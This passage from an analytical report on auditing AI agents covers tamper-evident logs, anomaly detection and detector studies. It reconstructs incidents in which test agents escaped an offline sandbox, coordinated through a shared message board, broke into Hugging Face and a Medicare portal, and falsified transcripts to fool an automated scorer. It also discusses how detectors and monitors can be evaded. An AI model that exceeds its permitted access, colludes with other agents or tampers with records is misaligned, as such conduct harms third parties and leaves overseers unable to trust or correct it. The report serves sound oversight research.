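The ledger from Ojewale and colleagues is at level 2. Its published code writes one entry per line to a text file and relies on the hash chain alone, though the wider design allows for signatures and for registering hashes with an outside timestamping service. The ledger mainly covers the life of a model: which dataset a company registered, when training started, how the model scored, when it went into service and with what settings. Human decisions have their own entries, where staff can record an approval, a waiver of a control or a formal statement, with the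 reasons and the scope.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators could look up which version of the model was live that day, which prompt template it used and who had approved the release. The same ledger would show who had approved putting the email agent into service. Nian and colleagues point out that the ledger has no standard events for tool calls, handoffs between agents or retries. The code accepts custom events, so a deployer could add the five entries of the email log but would have to design the fields itself.

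The ledger has two other limits by design. It does not keep entries confidential, so a deployer has to add encryption and access controls. It also shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. An auditor who saw that the bank changed a prompt on Monday and that complaints began on Tuesday would still have to investigate whether the two were connected.

Its approval entries also depend on what people type. The tool asks for the responsible person's name and reasons, and the hash protects the answers whether or not they are correct.

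### Testing the claims

The NL Protocol specification, which covers agents' access to secrets, states that its hash chain "ensures that any tampering is mathematically detectable". This is true only if the checker has a hash that the tamperer could not replace. Even then, the chain shows only whether anyone has changed or deleted entries. It cannot reveal entries that were false when written or events that nobody recorded.

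*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a "self-verifiable" archive of an agent's session for the company SwarmSync.AI. The archive contains a hash-chained log, a signature over the chain and a script that checks both. Including the script is convenient, but anyone who forges the archive can also forge the script, so a careful recipient would use a separately obtained copy. The recipient also has to learn from another source whose key made the signature. If the key is the deployer's, the archive shows that the deployer stands by this version of events.

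Logs are also often called immutable because they are kept on storage that physically prevents changes. Crosby and Wallach object in their slides that the security of such "write only" appliances depends on their operating correctly. A customer who cannot inspect the appliance has to trust that it does.

AGTP-LOG, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), comes closest to addressing independence. The platform that operates the log signs each entry with a key the agent cannot access, so the agent cannot forge its own trail. This is an improvement over letting the agent sign its own entries. However, the operator can still forge entries, and the proposal leaves the roles of outside witnesses and monitors to a later version. The agent may also have supplied the information that the operator signs.

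So cryptography can show that entries are unchanged, provided an outsider holds a hash or signed root and someone compares it with the log. It can also reveal deleted entries. To check for events that never reached the log, and whether the entries were true and independent of the agent, a deployer needs separation of duties, which means that no single person or program can act, record the action and check the record. This matters in practice because the Hugging Face incident, covered in the next section, involved falsified transcripts.

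A gateway that the agent cannot modify should write the entries, so that the log is independent of the agent. The August version of Sharif's format has a field for naming the component that wrote a record. If the field is empty, a reader must assume that the agent wrote the record. A company can enter a false name, so an auditor would still want to see how the system is set up.

Checking that the log is complete requires a second record kept by someone else. The deployer can compare its "Send" entries with the mail service's own log, and if a delivery has no matching entry, the deployer's log has a gap. Another IETF proposal would have several parties generate audit records for this kind of system. But the mail service never received the blocked draft, so the deployer can't use that service's log to find a missing "Block" entry. To make that possible, the policy check would have to run separately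 from the harness and keep its own log.

The truth of log entries is the hardest property to ensure, but signatures can help if the right person makes them. E-09 could approve draft B by signing the draft's hash with a key that neither the agent nor the harness can use. Proof of the approval would then not depend on the harness's record, and the signature would cover only that exact draft. The signature would not show whether E-09 had read the draft.

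## What logs have shown about agents' behaviour

Even a complete and accurate log has to be interpreted. An investigator can ask four questions, roughly in order of increasing difficulty: what the agent did, in what order, what caused a particular step, and what the agent was trying to achieve. The email agent's five log entries answer the first two questions, but they don't show why draft A contained an account number or whether draft B was an honest correction.

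In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three groups reconstructed the attack from different records, so the case is a good test of what logs can reveal.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave each other messages there. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people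 had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to enter part of the company's production infrastructure.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The terms let OpenAI set the period they studied and redact non-public details.

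### What the agents did

Hugging Face's first account mentions a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 recovered actions. The company sorted these into about 6,280 groups, according to a longer extract from skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

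Hugging Face could tell from these records which credentials the attacker had touched, and could separate real damage from decoy activity, but it could not tell who the attacker was. According to the July disclosure, an autonomous system carried out the attack through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and the company did not know which model powered it.

OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The attacker that looked like a single system to Hugging Face was therefore hundreds of separate runs, each with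 its own assigned task.

METR also checked whether its records were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this sample, it estimated that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of an agent's environment wiped recent history. Some agents had also communicated through other channels, which the copy of the board did not include.

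Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. A hash chain would not have exposed entries that were false from the start. METR found that the cases it saw were easy to spot, but its search missed some that the investigators knew about, and they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record from the one that METR received.

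### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. This is a serious gap when hundreds of agents act at once, because the order of steps within one transcript does not show whether agent A posted a stolen credential before or after agent B used it. METR estimated the times by its own method and checked its estimates against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

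A table of key events in OpenAI's report puts the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, nearly two days and ten hours later. This closely matches Hugging Face's statement that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The earliest of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July, so the total presumably includes preparation outside its systems.

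### Who can read a thousand transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 of them would total roughly a billion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 20 years. METR's investigators had six days, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and inspected selected passages themselves.

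METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered most, so the investigators had to rely largely on their judgement.

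The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but doubts that it would have caught such a lie.

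Human readers made mistakes too. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a large project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They might never have found this out from the messages alone.

These problems have little effect on the main counts, because METR could check them against two sets of records. They matter more for the anecdotes and for claims about how the agents reasoned, where the investigators often relied on summaries. Without summaries, they could have read only a tiny fraction of the material. Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse its log and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

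A deployer that plans to investigate incidents this way should test its tools in advance. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for hacking-related content.

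### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent's failure may become visible long after the step that caused it. For example, a summary may drop an instruction that the agent later breaks. An investigator who looks only at the later step would miss the cause.

Some benchmarks test whether a program can identify the step that caused a failed run from its log. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a set of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. Models built for long inputs also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of hand-annotated traces. The 14.2% is an early result, so newer methods may do considerably better on Who&When.

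Part of the difficulty is that logs often lack the fields that Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records add. Ordinary failures are also messier than the faults they planted in their tests. In other experiments they cite, errors spread further in longer chains of agents, and agents that simply retried a failed task repeated the same underlying error. Ten failed attempts in a log may therefore have a single cause, at a step before the first attempt.

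For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI looked for conditions that made the behaviour more likely, which is more realistic than trying to find a single step that caused it. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Both findings suggest that agents turned to the board after failing at their tasks for a long time. But the findings are correlations, and the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate because agents tend to work longer on harder tasks.

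Changing one condition and running the agent again is a better test of a cause. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the harness and standing instructions from Codex, its public coding product, and found that their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good evidence that the bare test setup contributed to the attack. However, OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and the test changed both the harness and the instructions, so it doesn't separate their effects.

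METR could not run such tests on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A deployer could face the same problem after a provider retires a model. The deployer would still have the log, but nobody could rerun the step to test an explanation.

### What the agents were trying to do

The three groups disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred, in the passage that Schneier quotes, that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make a false success look genuine. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

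METR's reading is better supported, partly by the order of events. Within hours of setting up the message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little reason to break into a company two days later to steal answers. But they had a reason to study the scorer, because they mistakenly believed that it would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check. Hugging Face could not have known any of this from its own logs.

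Still, the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. OpenAI's report also describes agents downloading private benchmark material from Hugging Face, which would fit an attempt to steal solutions at least as well.

The rest of METR's evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought. These showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly because they thought the research would be useful to the group and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". A log of commands would look much the same if the agents had believed they had permission. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because clearer instructions might stop an agent that misunderstood its limits but would probably do less for one that understood and ignored them.

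The false entries in these transcripts look the same whether the agent meant to fool a person or a program. In every case METR saw, the agent's written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Measuring a motive across many transcripts is less certain than counting actions. METR used an AI classifier to find agents that had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. The classifier flagged at least 20% of the agents. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50%.

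### Why a chain of thought may mislead

A chain of thought is text that the model produces, so it isn't a direct record of the computation that led to an action. Suppose the email agent writes "the customer will need the account number" before it writes draft A, and the customer's record contains an old letter with that number in it. The letter may have led the agent to include the number, and the sentence about the customer's needs may just be a plausible justification. An investigator could test this by removing the letter and rerunning the step several times. If the number no longer appears in the drafts, the letter was a cause, even though the chain of thought never mentions it.

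For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write their records. They assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An investigator can use a chain of thought to decide where to look, but needs other records or a rerun to confirm the explanation.

The reasoning may also become less candid if a model expects someone to check it. OpenAI calls the July agents "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception, and METR noticed that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning even while they tried to disguise their actions. One agent's reasoning includes the line "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR does not know why the agents assumed this, but suggests that they may have learned not to worry about anyone reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what they write there. If so, this openness depends on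 how a company trains its models, and agents from another provider might not show it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Investigators should therefore not assume that transcripts from newer models will be as revealing as those from July.

Many deployers would not have this evidence. METR received the raw chains of thought from the company that made the model, while a Codex customer gets a summary and an encrypted block. With only these, an investigator at an ordinary company could probably reconstruct what its agents did and in what order, but would know roughly as much as Hugging Face did about why they did it.

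### How long discovery took

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself from a combination of security signals, which its anomaly detection system sorts using a language model. According to METR, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first leak. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

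OpenAI took longer to learn that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts. The companies then found that an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at a week, which is about right counting from the end of the attack, though it was nine days from the first leak.

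A lack of data does not explain this delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
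- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand its significance. So nobody with the authority to stop the tests had recognised the pattern, although OpenAI's logs and alerts had shown much of it before the attack.

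OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the claim after the event, when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who saw the message board let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

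The Australian government's systems failed to detect the breach when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for information on medical spending and, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, got around blocks on its access. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data rather than patients' records, and that the government will examine why its systems missed the breach. The agent also visited three other government websites, but officials said it had only read public information there, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

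OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. It told the Australian government almost four weeks later, in an email to a public inbox on 10 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Government staff read the email on 11 September but didn't tell the national cybersecurity agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

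The exposure at Meta in March 2026 lasted two hours, but Srikumar and Nguyen do not say who caught it.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from its own side | Its anomaly detection | At most about two and a half days |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert and contact with Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old records | About eight weeks; the government learned after 12 weeks |
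| Meta internal agent | Not stated | Two hours |

Four rows are too few to establish a typical delay. They also leave out undiscovered incidents, so the true average is probably longer than these cases suggest. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its earlier training and test runs, although the evidence had been in its records since June.

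## Detecting deviations from an agent's normal behaviour

Anomaly detection is meant to flag behaviour like the Medicare access without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes it as treating anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect. For an agent, the software learns from past runs what is normal and flags runs that depart from it.

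Companies also use checks that need no model of normal behaviour. Signature detection looks for known attacks, such as a phrase in a web page that attackers have used to hijack other agents. Rule enforcement blocks anything the company has forbidden, such as an account number in an email. If the email agent read forty customer records in a run that should need one, an anomaly detector might flag it, but these checks would miss it unless someone had seen that attack before or had written a rule against it.

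The drawback is that unusual behaviour is often harmless, and the detector can miss harmful behaviour that is routine. The agent's first email in Portuguese would probably stand out, although nothing is wrong with it. If the agent has disclosed account numbers every day since the company installed it, the detector will have learned to treat that as normal. Axelsson warns that attackers can also teach a self-learning detector to accept what they do. He notes that by 1988 researchers were already suggesting combining anomaly and signature detection in one system.

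### Odd alone, odd in context, odd together

A point anomaly is a single event that is unusual regardless of the events around it. If the email agent calls a payment tool it has never used before, a detector can flag the call from that one log entry.

A contextual anomaly is an event that is abnormal in its context but would be normal in another. For example, the agent queries customer records all day, but a query for customer C-71 is abnormal if E-17 asked for an email to C-44. A detector that checks the query without the request will miss the anomaly.

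A collective anomaly is a group of events that is unusual even though each event looks ordinary on its own. Suppose 300 runs in one night each email one customer's address to the same outside recipient. No single run looks wrong, so the detector has to compare runs, possibly across several employees' agents. The Hugging Face agents were partly a collective anomaly, since hundreds of supposedly separate runs were using one message board. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for such cases. The tool compares groups of runs, such as the same model on different benchmarks, and directs human reviewers to actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. Reviewers don't have to specify the misbehaviour beforehand, but they still have to decide whether the difference matters.

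### From a trace to an alarm

Developers first choose features, which are the measurable properties of a run that the detector will compare. *SoK* (2026), a review of how attackers can target agents, suggests the mix of tools, how often the agent calls them, their arguments and the cost. For the email agent, the recipients and the amount of data read would also be useful. Developers can only use features that the log captures, so a detector cannot learn the usual recipients from a log with no recipient field.

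The software then fits a baseline to past runs and scores each new run by its distance from that baseline. Suppose past runs read 1.5 customer records on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A run that reads four records is five standard deviations above the mean.

Someone also has to set the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. SC Media, a security trade publication, gives a sample rule that raises an alarm if an agent's output volume exceeds its historical average by three standard deviations. It also raises one if the agent uses a tool outside the set for its task, so the rule combines anomaly detection with a fixed check. If output volumes followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of harmless outputs would exceed the statistical limit. Real volumes often include a few very large values, which would probably make the share higher.

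In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) set the threshold so that it would flag a chosen share of runs known to have succeeded, 10% in their main tests. This avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve. They score each run by its least normal step, so that averaging across many ordinary steps can't hide a very odd one.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of events as its main feature, which counts and averages ignore. It needs only the inputs, outputs and sequence of tool calls, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It learns from normal runs which tools come before which others, and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a simulated clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to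 a referral to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks the order of the steps in a new run. A run fails this check if the agent picks a department before it looks up the symptoms. If the order is familiar, the system then checks the conditions, and a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails. This second check catches contextual anomalies that a detector based on order alone would miss.

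An alarm can go to a person or directly to a mechanism that restricts the agent. *SoK* recommends pausing the agent's actions, letting it continue only in simulation, or requiring human approval. At the same time, the company would revoke short-lived credentials and preserve the session for investigators. SC Media advises sending agent events to the security software that analysts already use, because a separate system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches".

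### Ten harmful calls in a million

Most events are harmless, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, or share of harmful calls, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of harmful calls and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one harmless call in a hundred. On an average day:

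- harmful calls flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless calls flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- precision, the share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Raising the detection rate to 100% adds half a correct alarm a day and leaves the 10,000 false alarms unchanged. For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector can flag only about 9.5 harmless calls a day, so the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.001%, a thousandth of its original value.

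Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks. He imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of alarms would be genuine. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions, limits how well such systems work. The anomaly detectors for which he found test results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

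He also cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. No one had run such experiments in computer security.

If checking an alarm takes five minutes, checking 10,000 takes more than 800 hours, or a full working day for about 100 people. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions can take more expertise than reviewing ordinary alerts. At a bank, for example, the reviewer may have to decide whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

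### Raising the precision

A deployer can improve these numbers without a better detector by scoring runs instead of calls. Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 runs of 20 calls each, and each harmful call is in a different run. The base rate then rises to 1 in 5,000. With the same detection and false-positive rates, there are about 500 false alarms a day, and precision rises to 1.9%. But the detector has to achieve the 1% false-positive rate on whole runs. One that flags 1% of harmless calls at random, and raises an alarm for any run with a flagged call, would flag about 18% of harmless runs.

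The company could also score only actions that would be hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million. If all ten harmful calls were among them, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 80 false alarms and a precision of nearly 11%. The company could hold those actions until someone had checked them. This approach would miss harm an agent caused through other calls, such as reading a record it had no reason to see.

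A second check that uses more computing power can filter the alarms from the first. If it also caught 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the original 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100, with nine correct alarms left. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a strange but harmless call may well trigger both. The approach also saves computing power compared with running the full analysis on every call. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced the overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what the light check flagged.

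### What network security learned

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why learned anomaly detection was so popular in network security research but so rare in working networks. Machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its examples, whereas anomaly detection has to find things it has no examples of. It works only if the training data covers nearly everything normal, and network traffic varies enormously even when nobody is attacking. Errors also do more harm than in an application such as film recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may be disastrous.

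They also described a semantic gap, in which a detector can flag unusual traffic without showing the analyst whether it is dangerous. Researchers also had little realistic test data because companies rarely publish their traffic, so good results in a paper might be weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a real network.

Agents share most of these difficulties, which may be worse for general-purpose agents. A coding agent's run today may have little in common with yesterday's. Model updates can also change an agent's behaviour. If an update makes the email agent query the database twice instead of once, every subsequent run may look unusual. Naagarajan and Streif found that their baseline failed when the agent changed and transferred poorly between domains, so each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic rechecks. Failing runs tended to be longer than successful ones in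 their airline tests but slightly shorter in their retail tests, so even run length needs a separate baseline for each job.

Refitting the baseline often creates the opposite problem. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which is about ordinary security logs, explains that statistical detectors can lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, because it gradually becomes part of the baseline. An agent that reads slightly more customer data each week might never trigger an alarm. A deployer could instead rerun a fixed set of known tasks after each model update and refit the baseline only on runs that someone has checked. This might not take many runs, since the calibration in Naagarajan and Streif's tests stayed stable with as few as five successful ones.

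Unfamiliar tools can reduce a detector's accuracy more than unfamiliar tasks do. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on records of tool calls and tested them on 35 tasks that were not in the training data. Accuracy did not measurably change, because the tools were the same. When they hid the identity of every tool, the false-positive rate of a detector that reads the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this increase, keeping the rate between 5% and 7%.

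The harness's automatic messages can cause false alarms. The detector described in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) treated them as user text and raised alarms over technical words in them, such as "timeout". Filtering out these messages reduced false alarms by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions.

In other ways, agents are easier to monitor than networks. An agent with a narrow role has fewer normal patterns for a detector to learn, and the email agent might need only three or four tools. Its log can record the tool, the recipient and the original request, which makes an alarm much easier to interpret than one raised by a burst of network packets. The harness can also hold an email for ten minutes while someone checks it, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

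These advantages depend on the deployer knowing what each agent is supposed to do. SC Media's sample rule compares an agent's actions with a registry of its permitted tools and tasks, but the article says most organisations lack a registry that detailed. It suggests starting with a manual list of the agents that affect important work, including each agent's tools and owner.

### Experiments on agent traces

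Published tests of anomaly detectors for AI agents usually contain far more attacks than a company would see. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that included both normal and abnormal runs. None of the evaluations varied that share. A detector can have high precision in such a test and still produce mostly false alarms in real use.

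The table therefore adds the precision each detector would have if 2% of runs were bad. "About" marks figures calculated from other published results.

| Detector | Test data | Bad runs detected | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, TraceAegis, two best models | Simulated clinic and procurement agents | 93–97% | about 3–8% | about 21–37% |
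| Abbasi and colleagues, tool counts and behaviour | Synthetic runs in five fields, some hijacked | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, sequence of calls | Same | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Naagarajan and Streif, internal states | Agents serving simulated airline and retail customers | about 63% | 10% | about 11% |

The detectors looked for different things in different data, so the table does not rank them. The two from Abbasi and colleagues learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so they are not pure anomaly detectors, though they use the same kinds of features. A bad-run rate of 2% is also high. At the earlier example's rate of one bad run in 5,000, every detector in the table would have a precision below 1%.

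Even when the share of runs that are attacks is fixed, precision depends heavily on the kind of harmless runs the detector sees. The detector that used tool counts and behaviour flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company can't know where in that range its own precision would fall until it has tried the detector on its own agents.

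Naagarajan and Streif looked for silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing a task but reports no error and sounds normal. Their detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. The activations separated failures from successes better than the length or wording of the transcript did. The researchers also used another language model to judge the runs, and it labelled 99% of them failures. A deployer that uses a commercial model through the provider's servers usually cannot read the activations, so it would have to rely on the weaker signals or ask the provider to run the detector.

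In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find procedural errors such as loops, wrong tool settings and work that continues after the task is finished. They used about 63,000 runs, half of them with an error that another model had inserted. TrajAD's precision was 82.9% and its detection rate was 82.5%. If both figures refer to the runs with errors, the false-positive rate was about 17%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 9% if only 2% of runs had errors. TrajAD can check a run at intervals and return the agent to the step before the error, but it identified the right step in only 54% of cases. A false alarm would also interrupt a run that was going well.

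### Whether the test data resemble real deployments

AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset that Abbasi and colleagues used for training, contains text that can reveal a run's category. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs but only about 5% of the attacked ones. A detector that read the full text was almost perfect on this dataset, probably because it had learned how the generating software wrote each category.

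The researchers then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. They measured how often a detector gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one, where random guessing would get 0.5. Every detector trained on AgentDrift got between 0.47 and 0.52, including the one that had been almost perfect. The same designs got 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so they could learn to detect hijacked runs in AgentDojo, but what they learned from AgentDrift did not transfer.

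AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did transfer between datasets, scoring 0.93 without training on either. But its false-positive rate varied widely. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in AgentDrift, which included the hard negatives.

Simulated customers can also distort results. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a detector that compared the wording of transcripts scored 0.805 on the same scale when GPT-4o played the customers. The score dropped to 0.547 when an open model played them, although the agent and its tasks were the same. Real customers might raise or lower the score.

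Liu, Ruan and colleagues came closest to a field test when they tried TraceAegis on a technology company's working system for finding software vulnerabilities. Testers planted 140 anomalies in the sequence of the system's actions, for example by making it write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis caught 132, or 94%. This shows that it can find planted anomalies in a real workflow, but the researchers give no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many alarms staff would have to check on a normal day.

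An attacker who knows about the detector may also be able to avoid it. Some features depend on text the attacker controls, and Abbasi and colleagues found that altering tool output could hide most attacks from some detectors. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still hijack an agent.

Speed is a smaller obstacle, since Naagarajan and Streif's detector scores a run in about a millisecond or less on one processor core. But both this study and the one by Abbasi and colleagues tested complete runs, so their detection rates count runs where the harm came before the alarm. To stop an agent from sending an email, a detector would have to decide from the earlier steps alone, which provide less evidence.

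Because the precision is low, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. A company with time to read 50 runs a day could read the 50 with the highest scores, which should find more problems than a random sample if the detector works on its agents. They add that a company could use a cheap detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them. The alarms should therefore be part of the audit trail, so that an outsider can see if someone has removed any.

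## Detecting prompt injection while an agent is running

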